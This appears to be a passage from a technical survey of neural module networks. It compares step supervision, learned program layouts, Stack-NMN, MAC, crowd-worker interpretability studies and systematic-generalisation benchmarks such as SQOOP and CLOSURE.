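Labels for steps are expensive, and hiding words lowers accuracy. *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to improve DROP modules without doing either. "Who kicked the longest field goal?" and "How many field goals were scored?" both contain the step find[field goal], so this step should return the same thing for both questions on the same passage, but it often did not. BERT processes the question and passage together, so the vector for "field goal" differs between the two questions. When the question asked for the longest field goal, find selected it directly, although the program had a separate find-max-num module to do that.

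The group added a term to the training objective that penalises such disagreement. If P and Q are the outputs of the shared step in the two questions, the penalty is

KL(P ‖ Q) + KL(Q ‖ P)

where KL measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty needs no correct output for the step, nor even an answer to the second question. A template could therefore turn "Who kicked the longest field goal?" into "What were the field goals?" and pair the two. Templates supplied partners for 10,882 of the 18,299 training questions. The group also found 7,018 pairs already in the data and used a language model to generate 2,632 more questions.

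On a part of DROP that the modules cover, answer F1 rose from 70.3 to 73.5, slightly above the 72.8 of the black-box model MTMSN. The faithfulness score, on the same cross-entropy measure, improved from 46.3 to 13.0. These scores are not comparable with those in the table above because the questions and the version of the network differ. F1 also rose on programs with structures not seen in training, from 29.5 to 47.2 in one test and from 55.6 to 62.3 in another.

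A smaller experiment, limited to questions about the longest, the shortest and the number of events, tested how many kinds of question the pairs have to connect:

| Questions with partners | F1, longest and shortest | F1, counting | Faithfulness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 82.1 | 36.2 | 110.4 |
| longest and shortest | 85.5 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| longest and counting | 81.4 | 43.0 | 99.2 |
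| all three | 85.4 | 58.8 | 25.9 |

When only "longest" and counting questions have partners, the find module can satisfy the penalty by returning the longest field goal for every question, which is consistent but wrong. Adding partners for "shortest" questions rules this out, because the same output must now work for both the longest and the shortest. The untreated network scored 82.1 on "longest" and "shortest" questions even though its find module was badly wrong, so a good score on one type of question is poor evidence that the network's intermediate steps are correct.

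Aissa, Ferecatu and Crucianu (2023), in *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning*, used labels more heavily. They computed the correct output of many steps from GQA's annotations of photographs and trained modules to match these outputs. Early in training, they also often replaced a module's input with the correct one, so that a mistake in the first step would not spoil the rest. Accuracy was 54.8% with input replacement alone, 59.8% with output matching alone, and 63.0% with both.

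When a correct input replaces a module's output, the training signal from the answer stops there and the earlier modules learn nothing from that answer, which explains the first figure. The comparison includes no version trained on answers alone, so it does not measure the full effect of the labels. Aissa and colleagues also judged the intermediate outputs only by looking at examples, although a numerical test had been available for three years.

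### Separate parts, and steps that matter

Dividing a network into parts does not by itself give the parts separate jobs, even when nobody has named them in advance. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) varied how strongly the parts of a small network were connected and found that they took on distinct functions only when the separation was extreme. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) trained about 20,000 models on artificial tasks with known rules. Modular networks did somewhat better than undivided ones, but when they learned the division of labour from the task alone, they fell far short of networks whose modules each handled one rule, especially when there were many rules.

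*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (August 2026) suggests that the right training pressure can produce specialised parts with little loss of accuracy. Its method makes groups of neurons compete for inputs, so that each picture activates only a few groups and different pictures activate different ones. Accuracy stayed close to that of the ordinary network, and some groups came to respond to categories such as dogs or vehicles. A person still has to work out what each group does after training, whereas the modules in a module network are named beforehand and must learn to do what their names say.

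All the scores for named modules above measure whether a step is correct, not whether the answer depends on it. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) measured both in models that explain their judgements of pictures in writing. Training on good explanations raised the share of explanations that fitted the picture from 61.5% to 79.3%. But it also made the judgements depend less on the visual evidence that the explanations relied on. When the researchers altered that evidence, the trained models responded to the change less often, with sensitivity falling from 75.1% to 65.7%.

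A module network's design can rule out part of this gap. With Sum-count, the probabilities from the previous step fully determine the count, so if they are wrong, the count will usually be wrong too. Layer-count does not guarantee this, even if step labels make find and filter perfect, because the features of a single box may already contain information about the rest of the picture and the sentence.

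## Who decides the layout, and whether people can follow it

People can read a program because it is discrete. At each step the network runs one module, such as find or count, never a mixture. This also makes the parser hard to train. Gradient-based training calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. If the parser gives count a probability of 0.6 and exist a probability of 0.4, the system runs count because it is likelier. Raising the probability of exist to 0.41 doesn't change the program or the answer, so the gradient is zero, even if exist would have been better.

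Andreas and colleagues mostly avoided the problem. Their original network used fixed rules to write programs, and their 2016 system learned only to choose among three to ten candidates that a grammatical parser had produced. When Johnson and colleagues built the CLEVR dataset, they tried the 2016 system and found that its parsing rules failed on such complex questions. A parser for CLEVR therefore had to learn to write programs, either from correct examples or by trial and error.

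Trial-and-error training usually uses REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The parser samples a program according to its probabilities, the executor runs it, and training makes the program more likely if the answer was good. Johnson and colleagues explain that this is difficult when both parts start untrained. The parser must find the right program before the executor has learned to carry out its functions, when the correct program gives no better answers than a wrong one. The executor must learn from programs that may not fit the question.

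They therefore trained the parser on a small set of correct programs, then trained the executor on the parser's output, and used REINFORCE only at the end to adjust both. With 9,000 correct programs, the system reached 88.6% on CLEVR, nearly seven points lower than with 18,000.

### The End-to-End Module Network

The End-to-End Module Network (N2NMN), introduced by Hu and colleagues in 2017, uses a parser like those then common in machine translation. One recurrent network encodes the question, and another outputs module names one at a time. The names form a program in reverse Polish notation, which puts a function after its arguments, so count(relocate(find())) becomes find, relocate, count. Because each module takes a fixed number of inputs, a valid sequence corresponds to exactly one program.

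These programs contain no words from the question. The network has a single find module for everything it might look for, and supplies it with a weighted average of the question's words:

uₜᵢ = vᵀ tanh(W₁hᵢ + W₂hₜ)

αₜᵢ = exp(uₜᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uₜⱼ)

xₜ = Σᵢ αₜᵢ eᵢ

Here hᵢ is the encoder's output at word i, hₜ is the state of the second network at step t, eᵢ is the vector for word i, and v, W₁ and W₂ are learned. The weights αₜᵢ add up to one. If the question mentions a matte ball, a find module that works as intended receives mostly "matte" and "ball". Berlot-Attwell points out that sharing one module lets the network apply what it learned about dogs to finding wolves, though the word weights can also leak other parts of the question into a step.

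The probability of a whole layout l is the product of the probabilities of its modules. Training minimises the expected error over layouts, L = E[ℓ(l)], where ℓ(l) is the error of the answer when the network runs layout l. The gradient has two parts:

∇L = E[ℓ(l) ∇log p(l | q) + ∇ℓ(l)]

The second term trains the modules in the layout that ran, in the usual way. The first trains the parser and requires only the size of the error, not a derivative through the choice of modules. To make the gradient estimate less noisy, Hu and colleagues subtract a running average of recent errors, b, from ℓ(l). If b is 1.0, a sampled layout with an error of 0.2 gives a difference of −0.8, and training makes that layout more likely. An error of 1.5 would make it less likely. The estimate is still crude because they sampled one layout per question and used a single number to rate all of its modules together.

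They made the search easier by starting with imitation. They used hand-written rules to convert CLEVR's correct programs into expert layouts. The parser learned to reproduce these layouts by minimising −log p(lₑ | q), where lₑ is the expert layout for question q. At the same time, the modules learned to answer questions using the expert layouts. They then dropped the expert layouts and continued training with REINFORCE.

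| Training | SHAPES | CLEVR | CLEVR, comparing two colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| original module network, expert layouts | 90.8% | 72.1% | 74.4% |
| N2NMN, search from scratch | 96.2% | 69.0% | 53.9% |
| N2NMN, imitation only | 100% | 78.9% | 52.5% |
| N2NMN, imitation, then search | – | 83.7% | 82.8% |

Searching for layouts from scratch was good enough for the 244 questions of SHAPES. On CLEVR, a model trained this way never learned to compare the properties of two objects. Its scores for comparing size, colour, material and shape were all between 48.6% and 53.9%, about what it would get by guessing yes or no.

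The last two rows show that the expert layouts weren't the best for these modules. In one example, the search added a filter module just before the final comparison. The filter removed attention from an area without objects, which corrected the answer. A person can read the new layout, but the extra filter cleans up another module's mask and doesn't correspond to anything in the question.

Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, and Yi and colleagues both give this network's CLEVR accuracy as 83.7%, the figure other papers usually cite. The instructions for the code of Hu, Andreas and colleagues list an expected accuracy of 83.6% on the validation questions. Mascharka and colleagues list 88.8%, which is probably a copying error, because their table also gives 88.8% for the network's score on comparing attributes, and the network's other scores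 there match the original results.

### Running every module at every step

A year later, *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) removed the discrete choice from training. Its Stack Neural Module Network (Stack-NMN) runs all its modules at every step and takes a weighted average of the results. The weights are continuous, so gradients pass through them. The gradient for each weight depends on what its module produced, so each question provides information about all the modules, whereas with REINFORCE it provides information only about the layout the parser sampled.

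A controller sets the weights. At step t it computes

u = W₂[W₁⁽ᵗ⁾q + b₁ ; cₜ₋₁] + b₂

w⁽ᵗ⁾ = softmax(MLP(u))

αₜₛ = softmax(W₃(u ⊙ hₛ))

cₜ = Σₛ αₜₛ hₛ

The vector q encodes the whole question, hₛ is the encoder's output at word s, and cₜ₋₁ contains the words the controller selected at the previous step. The semicolon joins two vectors, ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry, and MLP is a small neural network. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The second line uses it to weight the modules, and the third uses it to weight the words. w⁽ᵗ⁾ determines how much each module counts at this step, and cₜ is the mixture of words that the modules receive.

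There are nine modules: *find*, *transform*, *and*, *or*, *filter*, *scene*, *answer*, *compare*, and one that does nothing except pad short programs to a fixed number of steps. *Answer* replaces the separate N2NMN modules for counting, checking existence and describing an object. The module names are therefore less specific, since an *answer* step may count objects or identify a colour.

A network that compares two objects must keep the mask for one while it looks for the other. Stack-NMN stores its masks in a stack, a list in which modules can add or remove only the top item. It consists of L masks, A₁ to A_L, and a pointer p, a list of L numbers that should be 1 at the top of the stack and 0 elsewhere. To add a mask z, the network shifts the pointer up by one place and then computes

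Aᵢ ← Aᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + z pᵢ

To remove the top mask, it reads z = Σᵢ Aᵢpᵢ and shifts the pointer down. For the question "Is the cube the same colour as the thing left of the sphere?", a clean run would look like this, leaving out the uniform mask with which the stack starts:

| Step | Module | Words | Stack afterwards, top item last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | find | cube | cube |
| 2 | find | sphere | cube, sphere |
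| 3 | transform | left | cube, thing left of the sphere |
| 4 | compare | same colour | empty |

In practice, every module m runs on its own copy of the current stack and produces a new version, A_m and p_m. The network then averages the versions:

A⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Σ_m w_m⁽ᵗ⁾ A_m⁽ᵗ⁾

p⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = softmax(Σ_m w_m⁽ᵗ⁾ p_m⁽ᵗ⁾)

The softmax in the last line should sharpen the pointer. As printed, it would blur it, turning (1, 0, 0) into about (0.58, 0.21, 0.21), so the working version presumably multiplies the numbers by a constant first. The final answer adds up the scores y_m from the answer and compare modules over all steps, again with their weights:

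y = Σₜ Σ_m w_m⁽ᵗ⁾ y_m⁽ᵗ⁾

This made expert layouts much less important:

| System | CLEVR, with expert layouts | CLEVR, without |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, N2NMN | 83.7% | 69.0% |
| Johnson and colleagues | 96.9% | did not converge |
| Mascharka and colleagues | 99.1% | not possible |
| Hu and colleagues, Stack-NMN | 96.5% | 93.0% |

Soft layouts don't explain all of the jump from 69.0% to 93.0%, because Stack-NMN also uses image features from a newer network. A fairer comparison is how much accuracy each system loses without expert layouts, which is 14.7 points for N2NMN and 3.5 for Stack-NMN. On the VQA photographs, where a grammatical parser produced the expert layouts, Stack-NMN scored almost the same with them (66.0%) as without them (65.5%).

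Pahuja and colleagues reached 91.4% on CLEVR with their own implementation, close to the original figure. Their version also passes the encoded question directly to the final classifier, bypassing the modules.

### Forcing one module per step

Soft weights make it harder to say which operation ran. Suppose that at step 3 in the example, transform has a weight of 0.6 and find has 0.4. Transform would replace the sphere's mask, while find would keep it and add a third mask on top. After averaging, the second place in the stack holds a blend of the sphere and the thing to its left, the third holds a faint copy of whatever find marked, and the pointer is split between the two places. No sequence of named operations would leave the stack in this state. But the illustrations in the paper show only the module with the highest weight, so a reader would see an ordinary transform step.

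Hu and colleagues report that such mixtures are rare after training. They measured the entropy of the module weights, which is 0 when one module has all the weight and about 0.69 when two share it equally. Without expert layouts, the average was 0.082, which they equate with more than 98% of the weight on one module. But the average would also be 0.082 if about one step in eight were split evenly between two modules and every other step put all its weight on one.

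A more direct test is to give the top module all the weight and see whether the answers change. Accuracy on the validation questions fell to 90.0% for the network without expert layouts and 94.8% for the one with them. Without expert layouts, the loss is 3.0 points if the group tested the network from the table above, or 3.9 if they tested a version that had also learned to locate objects from descriptions. With expert layouts, it is a little under two points for either version. The group concludes that the network works much like earlier, discrete module networks.

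That is true of most questions. But a loss of 3 points means that at least 4,500 of the 150,000 validation answers were correct only because of the mixture. For those questions, the readable program does not fully describe the calculation. The result with expert layouts is odder, because accuracy still fell by almost two points even though the average entropy was only 0.000075, low enough that at most about one step in 9,000 could have been an even split. Unless the group measured entropy and accuracy on different versions of the network, weights that look negligible must affect some of the answers.

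One solution is to use the discrete version for the final answers as well. The displayed modules would then be the ones that ran, but performance would drop by two to four points. Training might reduce that drop by pushing the weights towards a single module. Pahuja and colleagues added a term to the training objective that favours evenly spread weights at first, so that the network uses all its modules, and concentrated weights later.

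They also used soft choices inside the modules. Each node in a module computes a weighted mixture of six simple operations on its two inputs: minimum, maximum, sum, product, and returning one input or the other. Keeping only the strongest operation at each node lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 88.0%. But the modules have no names, only types such as "attention module with three inputs", so a person following the network has to work out what each module does, even when it is clear which module was chosen.

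### MAC: readable attention without named modules

Hudson and Manning went further and gave up the list of modules. Their MAC network (for memory, attention and composition) repeats one general-purpose cell, 12 times by default, for every question. Each cell has three parts:

- The control unit chooses which words to attend to, given the question and the previous step's choice, and outputs their weighted average, cᵢ.
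- The read unit scores each region of the image according to cᵢ and the previous memory mᵢ₋₁. It outputs a weighted average of the regions' features, rᵢ.
- The write unit combines this with the previous memory, in the simplest version as mᵢ = W[rᵢ ; mᵢ₋₁] + b.

A classifier then predicts the answer from the last memory and the encoded question. Although MAC is a holistic model, a person can see which words and regions had the most weight at each step. In one example, the attention moves from a tiny blue block to the sphere in front of it and then to a purple cylinder, which is the right order for the question.

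Hu and colleagues modelled Stack-NMN's controller on MAC's control unit, so the two designs have much in common. They differ in the names of the modules and in what passes from one step to the next. Stack-NMN passes masks, which a person can look at, while MAC passes a memory of 512 numbers. MAC's attention map shows where the network took information from, but not what it took or what the memory still holds from earlier steps.

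MAC reached 98.9% on CLEVR without any programs. With a tenth of the training questions, it scored 85.5%, while the other leading models that Hudson and Manning tested scored between 49.0% and 54.9%. So the advantage in learning from few examples doesn't require named modules. Some restrictions did help, though, since accuracy with a tenth of the data fell by 20.2 points when Hudson and Manning merged the control and the memory into a single state.

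The difference is largest on the questions that people wrote about CLEVR's pictures. After further training on these questions, MAC scored 81.5%, compared with 66.6% for the module network of Johnson and colleagues and 68.1% for Pahuja and colleagues' implementation of Stack-NMN. This gap of 13 to 15 points is too large to be luck. Johnson and colleagues' network had no module for finding an object with a unique shape. MAC correctly answered a similar question, about the colour of the object with a different size, although CLEVR's own questions do not require finding the odd one out. That single correct answer might be luck.

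Hudson and Manning describe MAC as transparent, but Mascharka and colleagues write that none of the other high-performing models on CLEVR, including MAC, lets people inspect its reasoning in an intuitive way. Neither group asked anyone outside its project to try inspecting a model's reasoning.

### Asking people

In their 2018 paper, Hu and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, whether they could follow the steps of Stack-NMN and MAC. The workers saw the steps as pictures showing the image attention, the most heavily weighted words and, for Stack-NMN, the module's name.

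In one task, workers rated how clearly they could understand what the model was doing, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear), on 200 examples per model. In the other, they predicted whether the model's answer was right without seeing it. This task used 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers from each model, so guessing would succeed half the time.

| System | Clarity, out of 4 | Correct predictions of success or failure | CLEVR accuracy |
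|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, expert layouts | 3.47 | 0.545 ± 0.069 | 96.5% |
| Stack-NMN, no expert layouts | 3.33 | 0.625 ± 0.067 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 0.565 ± 0.069 | 98.9% |

Workers clearly preferred the modular traces, rating them almost a full point higher on a four-point scale. With 200 ratings per model, that difference is far too large to be due to chance. The cause is less clear. MAC always showed 12 steps, more than Stack-NMN's average, and the extra length alone may make its traces harder to follow. The module names may also make a step seem clear whether or not they are accurate. Testing that would require a version with wrong names, which the study did not include.

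The predictions are much weaker evidence, because the 95% confidence intervals of all three systems overlap. The largest difference, 8 points between the two versions of Stack-NMN, would arise by chance about one time in ten if workers could predict both equally well. The group would have needed around 1,000 examples per model to reliably detect a true difference of 6 points, the size of the gap between MAC and Stack-NMN without expert layouts.

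Only Stack-NMN without expert layouts has an interval entirely above 0.5. The version with expert layouts got the highest clarity rating, but workers could not predict its failures detectably better than by guessing. A trace can therefore seem clear without helping people judge whether the answer is right.

Hu and colleagues suspect that the expert layouts are responsible. A network trained to imitate them may display an intuitive program that "may not actually be how it is solving the problem". Without an expert to imitate, the network learns its layout only from the answers, so the layout may reflect the actual calculation more closely. Their explanation fits the later finding that modules often don't perform the operations they are named for, but Hu and colleagues didn't test it, and the difference it is meant to explain may not be real.

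The workers may instead have done worse on the more accurate models because those models' mistakes were subtler, however good the traces were. Each model's 100 failures came from the questions it got wrong, which were 7% of the total for the version without expert layouts, 3.5% for the version with them, and 1.1% for MAC. A more accurate model may fail mainly on cases where anyone would find the mistake hard to spot. Hudson and Manning found that most of MAC's errors on CLEVR were counts that were off by one or involved heavily hidden objects.

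Even the best result would be of limited use in practice, where failures are much rarer than in the test. Suppose the model is right 93% of the time, and a person correctly judges 62.5% of its right answers and 62.5% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the person would flag as wrong 44 of the 70 wrong ones but also 349 of the 930 right ones, so only about one flag in nine would be correct.

Hu and colleagues consider their results consistent with a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, since MAC is more accurate than their network but less clear. The trade-off holds for these two designs when neither has expert layouts. It doesn't show that readable steps must reduce accuracy on CLEVR, because the mask-based network of Mascharka and colleagues scored slightly higher than MAC, though it needed correct programs for training.

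The study also has no group of workers who saw only the picture and the question. Some questions are obviously hard, so people might predict a few failures without seeing a trace. *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020) describes a test that includes such a group. Crowd workers try to predict a neural network's wrong outputs, some with a machine-generated interpretation and some without, and the interpretation counts as useful only if it improves their predictions.

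Practice may also matter. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018) trains people to predict a visual question answering model's failures, and examines the effects of both explanations and familiarity with the model. Familiarity could be especially valuable with named modules. Someone who sees a single trace has little to go on except a module's name, but someone who has seen a find module repeatedly miss the same kind of object may learn to distrust it.

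## Whether restriction helps with new combinations

A restricted system might do worse on familiar questions and still do better on unfamiliar ones. If its modules have learned to find violins, find cars and recognise "under", it should be able to answer "Is there a violin under the car?", even if no training question mentions violins and cars together. Researchers call this systematic generalisation. A holistic network can fit the training questions in many ways, some of which fail on new combinations.

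One claim is that a network generalises better if its parts match the parts of the question. This is easily confused with the claim that a network generalises better if people can also understand those parts and the messages between them. If only the matching structure matters, a designer could give up readability and keep the benefit.

### The SQOOP test

Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Systematic Generalization* with a very simple dataset called SQOOP. Each picture contains five characters, chosen from 26 letters and 10 digits, at random positions. Each yes-or-no question has the form X R Y, such as "A left of B". X and Y are different characters and R is one of four relations, so there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions.

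For each left-hand character X, the group chose k right-hand characters and trained networks on those pairs only. When k is 1, training covers 144 questions and the test covers the other 4,896. The training set always had a million examples, so even when k is 1, the networks saw about 7,000 pictures per question. But if "A" always comes with "B", a network can learn the pair as a unit and never learn what each character contributes.

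The pictures rule out shortcuts, so the network has to locate both characters in the question. Both are always present. If the answer to "A left of B" is no, the picture still has some other character to the left of B, and A is still to the left of some other character.

One of the holistic models in the comparison was FiLM, which passes every picture through the same series of convolutional blocks. A recurrent network turns the question into two lists of numbers, γ and β, for each block, which then computes

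output = x + ReLU(γ ⊙ F(x) + β)

Here x is the block's input and F stands for convolutional layers that all questions share. The question can strengthen, weaken or shift each feature, but it cannot change which layers run or how they connect.

The module network had three modules, one each for X, Y and R. With the modules connected in the right way, it answered the test questions almost perfectly even when k was 1. MAC, the attention-based model of Hudson and Manning, got 13.67 ± 9.97% wrong, and FiLM got 34.73 ± 4.61% wrong (± gives the standard deviation between training runs). Guessing would get 50% wrong. When training included all the pairs, both models had error rates below 1%. They can therefore represent the solution, but training on few pairs often leads them to a different one.

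In 3 of 15 runs, MAC's error was only about 0.5%, well below its average. In those runs, one step focused on X and another on Y. A generic model can therefore learn to divide the task correctly between steps by itself, but not reliably.

Making MAC smaller did not help. Its error rose to 28.67% with one step instead of twelve, and it also rose with a penalty on large weights. Doubling the size of its memory lowered the average error to 4.62 ± 5.07%, but the size of that gain is uncertain because there were only five runs and their results varied widely. So a restriction doesn't improve generalisation just by shrinking the network.

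### Trees and chains

The three modules did well only in one arrangement. With h for the image features and f for a module controlled by one word of the question, the two main layouts are

tree: s₁ = f(X, h),  s₂ = f(Y, h),  s₃ = f(R, s₁, s₂)

chain: s₁ = f(X, h),  s₂ = f(Y, s₁),  s₃ = f(R, s₂)

and a classifier turns s₃ into an answer. Both layouts use one module per word, and the chain had little difficulty when training included all the pairs. With k = 1, though, it did barely better than chance, and it still failed badly with k = 18. Five chain networks trained in the same way hardly agreed with one another on the test questions, which suggests that they were more or less guessing.

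A likely reason is that, in a chain, the module for Y takes the output of the module for X as its input. If "B" only followed "A" in training, B's module has only received output from A's module, so the question "C left of B" gives it an unfamiliar input. In the tree, B's module always receives the picture itself, whatever X is. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the relation module can then learn to compare positions regardless of which characters are there.

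When the group gave the picture to every module in the chain, the chain's results rose to about the level of MAC and FiLM. A modular network therefore also needs connections that keep apart the things the question combines.

These results did not depend on readable messages, since the modules passed feature maps rather than masks. They did not depend on a more readable layout either, since a person can read "X, then Y, then R" as easily as the tree.

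### Learning the structure

People had chosen the tree network's layout and decided which word went to which module, while MAC and FiLM had no such help. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore used methods from the End-to-End Module Network to test whether the layout and word assignments could be learned in training.

To learn the layout, they combined the answers of a tree and a chain that shared their modules:

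p(yes) = p(tree) · p(yes | tree) + p(chain) · p(yes | chain)

Training could adjust p(tree) along with everything else. They tried modules with separate weights for each word and modules that share most of their weights. The table gives the test error for three starting values of p(tree), with the final value in brackets:

| Modules | k | Start at 0.1 | Start at 0.5 | Start at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
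| separate weights | 1 | 31.9% (0.08) | 1.6% (0.56) | 0.2% (0.96) |
| shared weights | 1 | 47.5% (0.00) | 0.8% (0.94) | 0.4% (1.00) |
| separate weights | 18 | 4.0% (0.59) | 0.2% (0.99) | 0.1% (1.00) |
| shared weights | 18 | 5.1% (0.02) | 0.2% (1.00) | 0.1% (1.00) |

If the tree layout started out unlikely, it mostly stayed unlikely. A chain can also fit the training questions, so training does little to move the model away from it. A starting probability of 0.1 is higher than we should expect in practice, because realistic questions allow far more than two layouts.

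Surprisingly, the network behind the 1.6% result never settled on a layout. Its tree layout answered about 99% of the test questions correctly, and its chain layout about 60%. The mixture of the two was usually right because the tree's mostly correct answers outweighed the chain's mostly random ones. So a network can generalise well without a single layout for a person to read.

In another experiment, the group fixed the tree and let each module learn how much weight to give X, R and Y. With k = 1, the average error was 27.2 ± 16.0%, worse than MAC's. With k = 2, nine of ten runs were almost perfect, compared with one of ten for MAC.

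They also measured how clearly the modules divided the words between them. If αₘ,w is the weight that module m gives to word w, the measure is

κ = min over w in {X, Y} of max over m in {1, 2} of αₘ,w / (1 − αₘ,R)

The measure κ ignores any weight on the relation word. It is 1 if X and Y each have their own module, and 0 if both modules ignore one of the characters. With k = 1, low error was associated with high κ. With k = 2, many networks generalised well with κ around 0.6. Giving each character its own module, which is also the easiest arrangement to interpret, mattered most when the training data was least varied.

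### CLOSURE: familiar phrases in new places

SQOOP's questions have only three words. In *CLOSURE*, Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019) returned to CLEVR, where many models answered 97% to 99% of questions correctly. CLEVR includes phrases such as "the same size as the brown cube", but only in certain kinds of question. The group wrote seven templates that put these phrases in other kinds of question. For example, one question asks whether a rubber object that is "the same size as the gray cylinder" is the same colour as a small shiny block. The pictures are of the same kind as CLEVR's, and the questions require no new operations.

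They tested the feature-map modules of Johnson and colleagues and a new kind of module that passes vectors. Both kinds of modules ran either programs written by a parser or the correct ones. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| New use of a "same as" phrase | FiLM | MAC | Feature maps, correct programs | Vectors, correct programs | Vectors, parser's programs | NS-VQA, parser's programs |
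|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| contains a spatial phrase | 93.4 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 98.3 |
| inside a spatial phrase | 62.0 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| in a comparison | 66.2 | 65.3 | 90.7 | 98.5 | 95.3 | 96.1 |
| in a comparison with a spatial phrase | 65.8 | 66.2 | 91.2 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| joined to a spatial phrase by "and" | 41.4 | 63.7 | 64.9 | 86.3 | 32.5 | 33.3 |
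| after "or" | 34.4 | 75.2 | 44.8 | 91.5 | 64.9 | 69.5 |
| after "or", with a spatial phrase | 35.2 | 70.4 | 47.9 | 88.6 | 47.4 | 50.4 |
| average | 56.9 | 73.8 | 73.8 | 94.4 | 75.6 | 77.2 |

The feature-map modules failed even with correct programs, averaging the same as MAC, which had no programs. They scored between 93% and 99% on the closest ordinary CLEVR questions, so they could carry out the individual operations but not reliably in new arrangements. This is a serious problem for module networks, because separate modules are meant to be recombined.

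The vector modules did much better with correct programs, but their average fell by 19 points when the parser generated the programs. The parser is a generic sequence-to-sequence network trained only on CLEVR's phrasings. NS-VQA runs fixed Python functions on a table of objects, so every step is readable and exact, but it got two thirds of the "and" questions wrong because the parser generated wrong programs. With the parser's programs, neither system was much better on average than MAC, and the results varied widely between runs.

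The results changed a lot when the group added 36 questions from each template, 252 in all, to the training data. When the added questions came with correct programs, NS-VQA scored 100% on every test. When they came with answers only, both program-based systems recovered on six of the seven templates but stayed at 51.2% (NS-VQA) and 40.8% (vectors) on the "and" questions, because the parser gave the correct program such a low probability that the search never tried it. MAC improved to 93.0% on the "and" questions but remained between 80% and 84% on the comparisons. So the program-based systems tended to adapt either almost completely or hardly at all, depending on whether the search found the right program.

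### Did narrower messages make the difference?

Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that feature maps carry too much information between modules. Their Vector-NMN builds each module from FiLM blocks that process the image features. A small network computes γ and β from the module's name and the vectors that earlier modules produced. The module keeps only the largest value of each feature across the image, so its output has 128 numbers, compared with 25,088 for a feature map.

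If this is what helped, making the messages between modules less expressive improved generalisation but made the messages harder to read. A person can turn a feature map into a rough picture of where something is, but the vector has no grid of positions to display, and its 128 numbers are unlabelled.

Berlot-Attwell objects that the two designs differ in more than the size of their messages. The vector modules also share most of their weights and have an architecture closer to FiLM. They all receive the image features, whereas in the older design only the module that starts a branch receives them. Any of these differences could explain the gain.

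Bahdanau and colleagues tested some of this in an appendix. They built one version that passes feature maps but gives every module the image, and another that also shares weights and uses FiLM blocks. Neither did as well on CLOSURE as on similar CLEVR questions, so they credit the step that reduces the output to a vector. That is reasonable evidence, but the comparison changes both the size of the message and its role in the next module. In the feature-map version with FiLM blocks, a module adds the incoming message to the image features as extra channels, while in the vector version the message sets γ and β.

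Vectors also do badly on some tasks. Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, divided the SHAPES questions into twelve templates, trained on seven and tested on the other five. Vector-NMN performed so poorly that they left it out of their results. It probably did poorly because the task requires detailed information about positions. A FiLM-based module that passes feature maps did best.

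They mainly aimed to improve the parser. They repeatedly replaced it with a fresh one, which learned briefly from its predecessor's programs. Regular patterns are easier to learn quickly than exceptions, so the programs should become more regular with each generation. With 135 correct programs, accuracy on the new SHAPES templates rose from 69.2% to 97.1%. On CLOSURE, with 100 correct programs, Vector-NMN's average rose from about 60% to 70%, although its score on the "and" questions fell from 40.0% to 33.5%. The method does not narrow any message or remove any operation, so generalisation again improved without a less expressive network.

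CLOSURE is also a fairly weak test. Berlot-Attwell points out that its questions are no more complex than CLEVR's, so a high score is necessary for systematic generalisation on CLEVR but not sufficient.

### How finely to divide the network

A designer also has to decide how much each module should cover. D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, compared three levels of division: one module for all operations, one for each group of related operations (such as all those about colour), and one for each single operation (such as those about one particular colour). They varied the level separately for the image encoder (which computes the image features), the modules in the middle and the final classifier. All the networks received correct programs.

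Their main dataset, VQA-MNIST, shows handwritten digits in five colours, three sizes and three levels of brightness, which makes 450 combinations. The networks trained on some combinations and answered yes-or-no questions about others. On familiar combinations, nearly all of them scored close to 100%. On new ones, the networks with a separate image encoder for each group did best, in some cases by about 15 points. A single shared encoder did worst, and a separate encoder for each operation fell in between. Training on ten times as many pictures of the same combinations did not help.

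They then made SQOOP harder by putting only the two characters from the question in each picture, so that in training each character appeared with only one other. Tree-shaped networks with a separate module for each word scored 88.5 ± 0.5%, and those with a single shared module scored 84 ± 2%. When the number of characters in each picture dropped from five to two, MAC's accuracy fell from 84% to 66%, while FiLM's rose from 70% to 77%. Even the right layout therefore doesn't guarantee generalisation when the pictures have little variety.

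Dividing Vector-NMN's encoder into eight groups gave mixed results:

| Test | One encoder | Encoder for each group |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-CoGenT, familiar colours and shapes | 98.0% | 94.4% |
| CLEVR-CoGenT, swapped colours | 73.2% | 77.3% |
| CLOSURE, average of the seven tests | 94.4% | 80.6% |

With colours swapped, accuracy on questions about an object's shape rose from 40% to 52%. The encoder for shape trains only on operations about shape, so it may rely less on colour. But the same division into modules lowered accuracy on CLOSURE by 14 points. D'Amario and colleagues suggest that more modules can be combined into more networks, so the networks for new programs may differ more from those in training. So the best division depends on whether the pictures or the programs are new.

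This experiment also separates the effect of structure from the effect of restriction. The divided network's eight encoders could all learn the same weights, so it can represent everything the shared network can, and more. It did better on the swapped colours even though it was more expressive.

### Transformer modules and meaningless groups

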